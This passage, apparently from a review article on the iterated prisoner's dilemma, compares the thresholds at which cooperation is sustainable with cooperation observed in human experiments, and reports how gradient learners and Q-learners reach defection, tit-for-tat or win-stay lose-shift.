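| 0, −1, −2, −3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | never | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 50, 32, 25, 12 | 0.72 | 0.90 | never | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 50, 40, 25, 12 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 50, 48, 25, 12 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The second row is common in machine learning papers, which often list its rewards as 1, −1, 2, 0, in the order CC, CD, DC, DD. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) use it with memory-one agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*. The third row comes from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent accounts for how its own play will change what the opponent learns. LOLA's table is the second row with 2 subtracted from every reward. The thresholds contain only ratios of differences between rewards,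 so adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change them. Such changes can still affect some learning algorithms. For instance, if a Q-learner's value estimates start at zero, they start too high for LOLA's table, where three of the four rewards are negative and none is positive.

The second and third rows are donation games, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the opponent b. Here T − R = c, while T − P and R − S both equal b, so grim trigger and tit-for-tat share the threshold c/b. For win-stay, lose-shift the threshold is c/(b − c), which is below 1 only if b is more than twice c. The two machine learning tables have b = 2 and c = 1, so their win-stay, lose-shift threshold is exactly 1. If b were 3, it would be one half.

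With the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, defecting once against win-stay, lose-shift gains 1 point immediately and loses 0.96 in the next round, a net gain of 0.04. Steady cooperation is worth 25 points more than steady defection, so an agent that estimates payoffs from noisy samples could easily miss so small a gain. It might then stay with win-stay, lose-shift for a long time even though the strategy isn't an equilibrium. An experimenter who wants to know whether agents can settle on the strategy should use a reward table further from the border. Bertrand and colleagues did this when they showed that Q-learners can move from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift. Their discount factor was only 0.6, but with their rewards that is enough to make win-stay, lose-shift an equilibrium.

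*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learners with people on the last three tables, which differ only in R. With R = 40, the risk-dominance threshold is almost the same as for the table with rewards 5, 3, 1 and 0, but win-stay, lose-shift is stable at any discount factor above 0.67. Two tables can therefore have similar risk-dominance thresholds but different stable strategies.

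### Changing one reward at a time

The next table starts from 5, 3, 1 and 0 and raises a single reward by half a point.

| Change | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift | Risk dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| T = 5.5 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| R = 3.5 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| P = 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.70 |
| S = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

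Raising R lowers every threshold, because it reduces the gain from defecting and increases what a defector loses afterward. Raising R to just 3.1 lowers the win-stay, lose-shift threshold to 0.90. Raising P makes punishment by mutual defection milder, which weakens grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. An increase in P of this size does not affect tit-for-tat, because its threshold depends on a single defection followed by a return to cooperation.

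Raising S lowers the risk-dominance threshold because it makes cooperating with an unknown opponent less risky. But it also raises the tit-for-tat threshold, because a defector has to accept S to restore cooperation, and a higher S makes that punishment milder. Someone who changes the rewards to encourage cooperation needs to know which effect matters for the agents involved.

The tit-for-tat formula gives another reason for the standard condition 2R > T + S. The ratio (T − R)/(R − S) is below 1 exactly when that condition holds, so without it tit-for-tat cannot sustain cooperation. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) finds a similar boundary in a model of two agents who learn from each other. When R equals (T + S)/2, almost no starting strategies lead to mutual cooperation, and more do as R rises above that value.

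### How well the thresholds predict what people do

The equilibrium threshold marks when cooperation is possible, and risk dominance is an attempt to predict when it is likely. Economists have tested both on people playing for money. After each round, the computer ends the repeated game with a fixed, known probability, so the chance of another round serves as the discount factor. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey published in 2018, pooled the raw data from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of rewards and discount factor, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Participants usually played many repeated games with changing partners. The table shows how often they cooperated in the opening round of their first, seventh and fifteenth games.

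| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the grim trigger threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| At or above it | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Below the risk-dominance threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| At or above it | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Both thresholds separate high from low cooperation, and the gap widens with experience. (The fifteenth-game figures cover fewer than half of the participants because many experiments ended sooner.) People cooperate fairly often at first even where cooperation can't be an equilibrium, then learn not to. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Dal Bó and Fréchette, concludes from this pattern that cooperation arises among experienced players only if it can be an equilibrium.

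It isn't sufficient, though. Where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, the survey finds cooperation rates similar to those in single-round games. It also reprints Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's 2012 estimates of the strategies participants used in one of Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiments. That experiment used the last three tables in the comparison above, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.75. With R = 32 and δ = 0.5, where cooperation can't be an equilibrium, an estimated 91% of participants always defected. In the two cases where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, the estimates were 66% (R = 32, δ = 0.75) and 76% (R = 40, δ = 0.5). In the three cases where it was risk-dominant, they were 49%, 11% and 0%.

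Even risk dominance doesn't guarantee much cooperation. Two of the pooled experiments had a discount factor of 0.875 and rewards equivalent to 4, 3, 0, −1 and 3, 2, 0, −7. Their risk-dominance thresholds are 0.4 and 0.8, so cooperation is risk-dominant in both. In the seventh repeated game, 86% of participants cooperated in the first experiment and no more than 35% in the second. The required belief p*, which is about 5% in the first experiment and 35% in the second, explains this difference better than whether cooperation is risk-dominant. Across the experiments where cooperation was risk-dominant, an increase of 10 percentage points in p* was associated with a fall of about 11 points in cooperation by the fifteenth repeated game. Where cooperation wasn't risk-dominant, p* had no clear effect by then.

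The sucker's payoff, S, affects cooperation in these data, as the risk-dominance formula implies. Two experiments with δ = 0.75 used games that differed only in S, with rewards (T, R, P, S) equivalent to 2, 1, 0, −1 and 2, 1, 0, −8. The grim trigger threshold is 0.5 in both, but the lower S raises the risk-dominance threshold from 0.67 to 0.9. Participants in the second game cooperated very little. Each experiment had only 20 participants, so this result is weak evidence on its own, but a statistical analysis of all the experiments also shows less cooperation where the loss from being exploited is larger.

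The experiments done so far can't show whether p* is a better predictor than the distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold, because the two measures are too closely correlated in them (−0.92). The experiments also provide little evidence about win-stay, lose-shift, because people hardly use it. Always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most human play.

It is less clear why the thresholds work, since few participants can be calculating them. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder offer a plausible explanation in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*. In their model, people learn only whether to cooperate in the first round of each game, and then respond to the previous round's outcome in a fixed way. The model predicts cooperation in new data at least as well as models with more parameters and machine learning methods that are harder to interpret. If many people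 begin by defecting, those who open with cooperation often get S and learn to stop, so a low S can discourage cooperation even if nobody calculates the odds.

People may also respond differently when their opponent is a machine. *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024) reports online experiments in which the theoretical threshold predicted human cooperation better when the opponent was a learning algorithm that maximised its own profit.

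### Tests on learning algorithms

Garrido-Merchán argues that when agents learn independently and their choices are noisy, they tend to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one with the highest payoffs. For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this would put the dividing line at 0.6. Simulations of Q-learners support the general idea, but the dividing line in those simulations is not that simple.

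*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) reports the largest test. Schaefer simulated pairs of Q-learners with one round of memory across 150,000 combinations of rewards, discount factor, learning rate and exploration rate, running 100 games of a million rounds for each combination. A pair counted as cooperative only if its final strategies returned to cooperation after mutual defection, which excludes grim trigger, and neither player was exploited more than half the time.

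Schaefer's predictor starts from the same choice between grim trigger and always defect. The choice is like a ball on a hill between two valleys, one for cooperation and one for defection, with the hilltop at p*. Schaefer measures how far the ball would fall into each valley, and the two drops are equal exactly at the risk-dominance threshold. Among the Q-learners, cooperation began to appear when the ratio of the two drops reached a critical value that depended on the discount factor, the learning rate and how often the agents explored. This ratio predicted where cooperation would begin better than risk dominance did.

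Schaefer then applied the rule to experiments with people, leaving out the adjustment for exploration. For discount factors above one half, this version is stricter than risk dominance. The cooperation rates of people and Q-learners in comparable conditions were highly correlated (above 0.8), but the comparison covers only 24 combinations of rewards and discount factor.

The boundary was sharp only when the discount factor exceeded the grim trigger threshold by more than about 0.5. The standard tables can't meet that requirement, because their threshold is already 0.5 and the discount factor must stay below 1. R is also exactly halfway between P and T in the 5, 3, 1, 0 table and in LOLA's table, but above halfway in every table in Schaefer's simulations. Win-stay, lose-shift, one of the main cooperative strategies that these Q-learners found, can be stable only when R is above halfway. The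 results may therefore not carry over to the standard tables.

Kasberger and colleagues compared Q-learners with people, using three values of R and four discount factors δ between 0.5 and 0.95. The Q-learners generally cooperated more as R and δ rose, which is consistent with the thresholds. But their cooperation rate never exceeded 60%, even with R = 48 and δ = 0.95, where every threshold is below 0.4. People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all 12 cases, significantly so in eight, and reached rates of up to 90%. When the researchers made the Q-learners explore more, they cooperated more than people in the cases most favourable to cooperation. The rewards hadn't changed, so the thresholds can't explain that reversal.

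An agent's starting point also affects what it learns. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies a relative of Q-learning and calculates the share of starting points that lead to grim trigger in an idealised version of the learning process. Over a range of discount factors, this share lies between 1/16 and 3/4, depending on the rewards, the discount factor and the algorithm's settings.

Learners can do poorly even when the rewards favour cooperation, as they do in LOLA's table. At Foerster and colleagues' discount factor of 0.96, both grim trigger and tit-for-tat are comfortably stable, and cooperation is worthwhile for a player who sees at least a 4.2% chance that the opponent is using one of them. Steady mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and steady mutual defection gives −2, but two naive learners trained against each other ended up averaging −1.98.

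## What gradient learners reach when they ignore each other's learning

The naive learners that averaged −1.98 used gradient ascent. Each learner works out how fast its payoff would change if it slightly raised each of its cooperation probabilities separately. These slopes make up the gradient. The learner then changes each probability by its slope times a small number, the learning rate, keeping the result between 0 and 1. Both learners update at the same time, so each improves its play against the strategy the other had before the update.

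Foerster and colleagues trained these agents in 2017 as a baseline for LOLA. In 50 training runs, memory-one agents that calculated their gradients exactly learned to defect after every outcome. They averaged −1.98, as did agents that estimated their gradients from sampled games. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports a similar result across a range of rewards. Its memory-one agents cooperated reliably only when the game was no longer a dilemma, because cooperating was the better move whatever the opponent did.

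### When it pays to cooperate more

The reason is easiest to see for reactive strategies in the donation game with cost c and benefit b. Let p(C) be the player's chance of cooperating after the opponent cooperated, and p(D) its chance after the opponent defected. The opponent's corresponding chances are q(C) and q(D). A player's reciprocity is how much more likely it is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so r₁ = p(C) − p(D) for the player and r₂ = q(C) − q(D) for the opponent.

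If the player cooperates in a share x of all rounds and the opponent in a share y, then in the long run

x = p(D) + r₁y and y = q(D) + r₂x.

The player's average payoff is by − cx. Solving the two equations gives the formula that Wolfe and Plotkin use:

[b(q(D) + r₂p(D)) − c(p(D) + r₁q(D))] / (1 − r₁r₂).

Substituting only the second equation into by − cx gives a more revealing version:

b·q(D) + (b·r₂ − c)·x.

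Against a fixed opponent, x is the only part of this that the player can change. Each extra act of cooperation takes c from the player's payoff and produces r₂ extra acts in return, each adding b. Cooperating more therefore raises the player's payoff if the opponent's reciprocity, r₂, is above c/b, and lowers it if r₂ is below.

With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2. The table applies the formula to three opponents.

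| Opponent | q(C) | q(D) | Reciprocity | Player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 − x |
| Close to tit-for-tat | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 + 0.8x |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A learner facing the coin-tosser lowers both its probabilities of cooperating, because it earns 1 by never cooperating and 0 by always cooperating. Against the near tit-for-tat player it raises both, because always cooperating earns 0.9 and never cooperating earns 0.1. Against the third opponent it earns 1 whatever it does, so its probabilities stay the same.

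Most random strategies resemble the coin-tosser more than tit-for-tat. If q(C) and q(D) are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the opponent's reciprocity exceeds 1/2 one time in eight, so both members of a random pair start above the threshold about one time in 64. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 isolated pairs with the same threshold, adding a little random noise to each step. After 1,240 steps, 98.9% of the pairs were cooperating in less than 5% of moves, and the rest were still cooperating almost all the time.

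Suppose both players start with p(C) = p(D) = 0.5. Neither reciprocates, so both begin to cooperate less. The slope for p(C) is proportional to how often the opponent cooperates, and the slope for p(D) to how often it defects, because the agent uses p(C) only after the opponent cooperates and p(D) only after it defects. As cooperation becomes rarer, p(D) falls faster than p(C). For two identical learners taking very small steps, (1 − p(C))² + p(D)² stays constant, so p(D) reaches 0 when p(C) is about 0.29. From then on both players defect, and p(C) stops changing because it is never used.

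This end point is an equilibrium. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, worked out every reactive strategy that is a best reply to itself in a class of games that includes the donation game. Applied to two actions, their theorem gives three kinds:

- p(D) = 0 and p(C) is at most c/b, so both players always defect.
- p(C) = 1 and p(D) is at most 1 − c/b, so both players always cooperate.
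- Reciprocity is exactly c/b, so the opponent earns the same whatever it does.

The two agents that began by choosing at random have reached an equilibrium of mutual defection, so each has learned as its rule intended. Cooperative equilibria also exist, but Meulemans and colleagues describe them as notoriously hard to reach when each agent maximises its own reward.

### Other rewards and more probabilities

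With rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold depends on how much the players already cooperate. The general formula in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives (1 + y)/(4 − x), which is 1/4 when both players always defect and 2/3 when both always cooperate.

Because the threshold rises as cooperation spreads, learning can stop partway. In simulations with these rewards, some pairs settled with both players cooperating some of the time but at different rates, and the one that cooperated less earned more. The exploited player had optimised its strategy with the same learning rule as the other, so the inequality came only from where the two had started. When R was 4.5, every pair ended in either full cooperation or full defection.

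Reactive agents always raise or lower both probabilities together, but the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy can move in different directions, which makes the outcome harder to predict. In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) calculated the slopes for 6,561 evenly spaced strategies, each playing against a copy of itself. They set b at ten times c, which is very favourable to cooperation, but all four probabilities were falling at 3,269 of these points and all four were rising at only 1,424.

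### A population with equal or varied learning rates

Each of Wolfe and Plotkin's 2,500 agents followed its average slope against the whole population, not its slope against a single partner. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1/2 and raised its opponent's by 1, so the threshold was again 1/2. The probabilities started at random values, but everything after that was deterministic. They had to stay between 0.001 and 0.999, which has the same effect as a small error rate. Every agent had a learning rate of 0.2 in one simulation, while in the other the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average.

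Agents in both populations first became less forgiving, meaning that p(D), their chance of cooperating after a defection, fell. Reciprocity averages zero among random strategies, and at the start every agent could gain by lowering both of its probabilities of cooperating. Forgiveness eventually fell to its minimum of 0.001 for every agent.

The slow learners kept their reciprocity because they lost their forgiveness later than the others. While the population was still mixed, p(C) and p(D) were both falling substantially, but the slow learners took such small steps that their own values barely changed. By the time those values had changed much, most of the other agents were defecting. An agent surrounded by defectors has almost no cooperation to return, so p(C) hardly affects its payoff, while each act of forgiveness still lowers its payoff by c. If all the others always defect, p(D) falls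 999 times as fast as p(C). A slow learner that started with a high p(C) therefore kept most of it while losing its forgiveness, and ended up close to tit-for-tat.

When forgiveness had reached its minimum everywhere, the agents with equal learning rates had the higher average p(C). The population with varied rates contained more outright defectors, but it also had the agents with the highest p(C), and these agents mattered more than the defectors. Two agents close to tit-for-tat that happen to cooperate will go on cooperating for many rounds, so they gain a lot from a small increase in p(C). According to Wolfe and Plotkin's formula, an agent with a reciprocity of 0.9 has its p(C) pushed up about 42 times as hard by one opponent like itself as it is pushed down by one unconditional defector. For an agent that nearly always defects, the ratio is only about 1.5.

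In the population with equal rates, p(C) kept falling until every agent always defected. In the other population, the agents close to tit-for-tat became more forgiving while others were still defecting unconditionally. As more agents reciprocated, the defectors also began to gain from cooperating. By step 5,800, every agent had a p(C) of 0.999, and average forgiveness was 0.41 and rising.

Forgiveness rose toward 0.499, which is 1 − c/b minus the minimum probability of 0.001. Apart from that correction, this is the most forgiving a strategy can be while still sustaining full cooperation, according to *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*. If average forgiveness goes higher, some agents gain by defecting, and the rest respond by forgiving less. Convergence was slow, and after 25,000 steps one of the 2,500 agents was still defecting often against cooperators. A population exactly at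 the end point would earn 0.499 per agent per round, compared with 0.4995 for unconditional cooperators and 0.0005 for defectors.

To check when the outcome was decided, Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates when forgiveness reached its minimum. The population that had learned at varied rates still went on to cooperate after every agent switched to the same low rate, and the population that had learned at equal rates still ended in defection after its agents switched to varied rates. Variation therefore had its effect earlier, by keeping some agents highly reciprocal during the collapse.

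### What Wolfe and Plotkin proved and what they simulated

The proofs cover parts of this account. The first theorem concerns a population whose forgiveness is already at its minimum, and gives one condition that guarantees the population reaches always defect and another that guarantees it reaches tit-for-tat. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, the condition for tit-for-tat is that the average of (r − 1/2)(r + 1) over the population is positive, where r is each agent's reciprocity. The tit-for-tat result assumes that forgiveness stays at its minimum, but Wolfe and Plotkin also prove that it would not. The always-defect result does not need this assumption.

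Neither population met either condition when its forgiveness first reached the minimum. The one with equal rates met the condition for defection by step 1,900, so defection was guaranteed from then on. The other became more forgiving before it met the condition for tit-for-tat, so its rise to generous tit-for-tat, like the initial collapse, was simulated but not proven. A second theorem shows that once every agent has the maximum p(C), the only distribution of forgiveness in which no agent has an incentive to change its own is the one where every agent is at 0.499.

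A third theorem shows that agents can never return to generous tit-for-tat if they all have the same strategy, with reciprocity below c/b, and the same, sufficiently small learning rate. Raising everyone's forgiveness by one millionth puts a population at the end point in this position, and in the simulation it then slid into defection. Many copies of one trained model that all updated in the same way would face the same problem, because there would be no differences between them for learning to preserve.

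When agents had different learning rates, the population recovered from the same disturbance. Wolfe and Plotkin also ran 500 simulations of each kind of population, moving a random share of 250 agents slightly away from generous tit-for-tat. Reciprocity recovered in every simulation with different rates and in none with equal rates. This result comes only from simulation, because the theorem applies only when every agent has moved to the same strategy.

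The effect of varied learning rates depends on the rewards and the size of the population. Populations with more variation cooperated at lower values of b/c, but at some values no amount of variation was enough. With 10 agents the outcome often depended on chance, whereas with 1,000 it was nearly certain either way. Random noise can also keep enough reciprocity in a population, even without varied rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added noise to every learning step in a large population with equal rates, that population also ended close to generous tit-for-tat.

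### Learning from a series of partners

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, had already found that selfish learners in large populations can learn to cooperate even when fixed pairs do not. They simulated 1,000 memory-one learners with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in games that lasted 10,000 rounds on average. When each learner kept the same partner, the average payoff fell to slightly above 1. When the learners changed partners at random before every step, the average payoff fell at first and then rose to 3, and by the end everyone had learned to cooperate.

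All of these agents had the same learning rate. Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the success to the brevity of the encounters, but this may not fully explain it. McAvoy and colleagues also solved equations for an infinite population of reactive agents, in which each strategy follows its average payoff slope against everyone, much as in Wolfe and Plotkin's model, and payoffs still rose to nearly 3. The reward table may explain the difference. With rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a reciprocity of just over 1/4 is enough for cooperation to raise an agent's payoff when nearly everyone defects, while Wolfe and Plotkin's agents needed 1/2.

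The starting strategies also matter. McAvoy and colleagues mostly drew them from a distribution that favours probabilities near 0 and 1, so more agents started close to tit-for-tat. With evenly spread probabilities, the population still came close to full cooperation, but it took about a million steps instead of 100,000. If every agent starts by always defecting, the population never leaves that state, however often the partners change.

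How much two learners cooperate at first is a poor guide to the outcome. A pair of unconditional cooperators and a pair of tit-for-tat players both begin by cooperating in every round, but when they learn in fixed pairs, the unconditional cooperators end in mutual defection and the tit-for-tat players keep cooperating. A tit-for-tat player has a reciprocity of 1, but an unconditional cooperator has a reciprocity of 0, so its partner gains by defecting.

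Learners in larger groups can learn to take turns when that earns more than mutual cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues used payoffs of T = 9, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1, where taking turns earns each player an average of 4. Most fixed pairs learned to defect. Learners in larger groups learned to cooperate, and those in still larger groups learned to take turns. There was no simple minimum group size, and groups only slightly larger than a pair did not always do well. Changing partners can also make learners do worse, as it did in a game where two players prefer different joint outcomes and have to settle on one. Fixed pairs came close to the best average payoff in that game, while learners with changing partners struggled to coordinate.

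## What Q-learners reach and when they find cooperation

A Q-learner separately estimates the value of each move after each outcome of the last round, whereas a gradient learner shifts its whole strategy in the direction that raises its average payoff. Because of this difference, the two kinds of learner can settle on different strategies, and a Q-learner cannot settle on tit-for-tat.

### The update rule

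With one round of memory there are four states (CC, CD, DC and DD) and two moves, so the agent stores eight numbers, called Q-values. It usually makes the move with the higher value for the current state, and occasionally makes a random move to explore. After each round it updates one value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + δ × max Q(s′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s is the state before the round, a the agent's move, r the reward, s′ the new state, and max Q(s′) the higher of the two values stored for s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old value moves toward the new estimate, r + δ × max Q(s′).

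Bertrand and colleagues set the rewards using a single number g between 1 and 2, with T = 2 + g, R = 2g, P = 2 and S = g. Their main example uses g = 1.8, which gives rewards of 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8. The discount factor δ is 0.6 and the learning rate α is 0.1. Suppose both players have just defected, and the agent values defecting again at 7 and cooperating at 6. It defects, as does the opponent, and its reward is 2. The new estimate is 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2, so the value of defecting moves a tenth of the way there, to 6.92. If both defect again, the estimate is 2 + 0.6 × 6.92 = 6.15 and the value falls to 6.84. The value of cooperating stays at 6 because the agent didn't cooperate in either round.

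Ueda notes that the eight values converge to the correct ones against an opponent with a fixed strategy, if the agent keeps trying both moves in every state. Convergence is not guaranteed when two Q-learners play each other.

### The three strategies that reproduce themselves

Suppose two players take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy. If both use the same strategy and it is the best reply to itself in all four states, neither player will change strategy. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies and found that only always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay lose-shift meet this condition. Always defect meets it at any discount factor, and the other two meet it when the discount factor is above their respective thresholds. Bertrand and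 colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Meylahn and Janssen for the same list.

The last round matters to a learner only because it determines the opponent's next move. The reward and the next state depend on the players' next moves. A best reply therefore makes the same move in any two states where the opponent's next move is the same.

Tit-for-tat violates this rule. A tit-for-tat opponent cooperates next whenever the learner has just cooperated, so the learner's best move is the same after CC and after CD. But tit-for-tat cooperates after CC and defects after CD. It can therefore be a best response to itself only if cooperating and defecting are worth exactly the same, which requires T + S = R + P and one particular discount factor.

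With rewards of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate in all four states. If two tit-for-tat players take turns learning, the first therefore learns to always cooperate. The second then learns to always defect, and the first learns to defect in response. Two gradient learners that start from tit-for-tat, however, keep cooperating.

The same rule eliminates the eight of the 16 strategies that react differently to CD and DC. One player's CD is the other's DC, so two copies of such a strategy would make opposite moves after those outcomes but the same move after CC. No best reply can do both unless the two moves are equally good. Of the remaining eight strategies, five cooperate in some state where the opponent is about to cooperate and would not punish a defection. Defecting there earns T instead of R and does not lower later payoffs, so these five are also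 eliminated, leaving the three that Usui and Ueda found.

Win-stay, lose-shift requires a discount factor above (T − R)/(R − P), which is 0.2/1.6 = 0.125 when g = 1.8. Bertrand and colleagues give this condition in their formal result but later restate it with T − P in the numerator. The later version must be a misprint, because that ratio is above 1 in any prisoner's dilemma (1.125 here), and no discount factor could exceed it.

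### From mutual defection to cooperation

Always defect reproduces itself, but Bertrand and colleagues proved that learners that start there can leave if their starting values are optimistic, meaning higher than the moves are really worth. In their model both players use the same table of Q-values. The table below continues the example above, with no exploration and with starting values of 8 and 8.5 after CC.

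| | Cooperate after DD | Defect after DD | Cooperate after CC | Defect after CC | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 | Always defect |
| After 17 rounds | 6 | 5.999 | 8 | 8.5 | Lose-shift |
| After 21 rounds | 6.50 | 5.999 | 8 | 7.99 | Win-stay, lose-shift |

Permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5, so the value of defecting after DD falls toward 5 and drops below 6 in round 17. Both players then cooperate after DD but still defect after CC, a strategy Bertrand and colleagues call lose-shift. They alternate between CC and DD, and the value of defecting after CC falls because mutual defection keeps following it. It drops below 8 in round 21, and both players cooperate in every round from then on.

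If the value of cooperating after DD started below 5, the players would never try it. If the value of cooperating after CC started below 6.5, they would alternate between CC and DD forever, because defecting after CC is worth 6.5 to players who alternate. The value of cooperating after CC must also start below 9, the value of permanent cooperation. The theorem sets upper limits on the starting values after DD as well.

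Developers can get suitable starting values by letting the agents play at random beforehand. Under random play, defecting is worth 7.25 and cooperating 7.05 in every state. These values exceed the theorem's limits, but by the same arithmetic the agents still reach win-stay, lose-shift after nine rounds, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The players never learn to punish in this example. Because they share a table and do not explore, they always make the same move, so CD and DC never occur and the values for those states never change. The final strategy defects after CD and DC only because the initial strategy did.

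A second theorem allows exploration. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, the players very probably reach either the win-stay, lose-shift policy or the lose-shift policy within a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. Both count as cooperative in the theorem, although two lose-shift players cooperate only half the time.

Bertrand and colleagues also ran 100 simulations for each of many combinations of the two rates. Cooperation was likely when both rates were small, and it never appeared when the players made the lower-valued move 20% of the time. The researchers say this is because win-stay, lose-shift is no longer stable at that rate. But by their own formula, the strategy stays stable for these rewards until the rate reaches about 26%, so something else probably contributed, such as random moves disrupting the learning.

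Sharing a Q-table makes cooperation much easier to reach. When the value of defecting after DD drops below the value of cooperating, both players switch to cooperation in the same round and each earns 3.6. With separate tables, one player would probably switch first and earn 1.8 while the other earned 3.8, so the first would learn to stop cooperating. The shared-table assumption fits two copies of one program that pool their experience, but not two programs that learn independently. Bertrand and colleagues call it the major limitation of their analysis.

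They also tested deep Q-learning, in which a small neural network replaces the table. The network trained first against a random player and then against itself, with a discount factor of 0.8 and exploration falling from 50% to 1%. It also went from always defect to win-stay, lose-shift, but by a different route. It first learned to cooperate after CD, then after DD and CC, and returned to defecting after CD only at around iteration 6,000. This suggests that the final strategy doesn't depend on using a table, though the experiment had only five runs and still relied on self-play.

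### Exploration, learning rate and chance

In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied two learners with separate values. Their algorithm, Expected SARSA, differs from Q-learning only in that it values the next state by averaging over the moves the agent might make there, including random ones, instead of assuming the best move.

Exploration makes win-stay, lose-shift harder to sustain, because a player who cooperates can count less on cooperation in return. With R = 1 and P = 0, their condition is

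δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²],

where ε is the chance that a player picks its move at random. For T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, the threshold is 0.50 without exploration, 0.60 at ε = 0.1, 0.73 at ε = 0.2 and 0.93 at ε = 0.3. Above about one third, no discount factor is high enough. Always defect is stable at every exploration rate.

A stable strategy may still be hard to reach. To measure this, Barfuss and Meylahn removed chance from the learning process, so that each update followed the average result of the current strategies. They started pairs of learners from 250 random sets of values, with a discount factor of 0.99. At best, 40–50% of starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift, and this happened only when the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1. Outside that range, more than half led to always defect. With a learning rate of 1, where each new estimate replaces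 the old one, at most one starting point in 64 led to win-stay, lose-shift.

When Barfuss and Meylahn reintroduced chance, cooperation rose. These learners updated their values after every 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, using the averages from those rounds, and over 80% of pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that runs of unusual results move pairs out of always defect and grim trigger more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift, so pairs gradually accumulate in win-stay, lose-shift. The simulations fit this explanation, since the shares of the other two strategies first rose and then fell, but they don't prove it.

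Cooperation also took a long time. Learners that updated after every round needed about a million rounds to cooperate almost always, while those that updated in batches needed about 100,000. Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated much less at their standard settings, so a cooperation rate for Q-learning is hard to interpret without the settings that produced it.

Slow learning can reduce total reward even when it eventually leads to cooperation. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, trained pairs of Q-learners on LOLA's reward table with a discount factor of 0.95 and exploration that faded over time. Agents that explored for longer eventually reached full cooperation. But agents that stopped exploring sooner, and didn't always settle on one outcome, received about 17% more total reward over the first million rounds. Win-stay, lose-shift can't be stable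 with these rewards, so if both players in a pair settled on the same cooperative strategy, it was probably grim trigger, which works only once exploration has almost stopped.

Chance can also leave the two players with unequal payoffs. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* maps cooperation across learning rates and discount factors. Cooperation is high when the learning rate is low and the discount factor is high. Along the borders between the map's regions, one player earns noticeably more than the other.

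### Q-learners without memory

A Q-learner that ignores the previous round has only two values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Two such agents can cooperate most of the time, even though neither can punish a defection.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) tested agents with the same family of rewards that Bertrand and colleagues later used. The agents had a discount factor of 0.9 and picked a random move 10% of the time. They defected when g was low, and when g was high they mostly cooperated, with short, irregular spells of defection.

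The cycle starts while both agents are cooperating. Each updates its value of cooperating in nearly every round, so that value stays close to what mutual cooperation is worth. It updates its value of defecting only when it explores, and because the opponent is usually cooperating then, that value slowly rises. Once the value of defecting exceeds the value of cooperating, the agent starts to defect, and the opponent soon does the same. Both now update the value of defecting in nearly every round, and it drops quickly. The value of cooperating, which they now seldom update, still reflects the earlier period of cooperation, so both return to cooperating.

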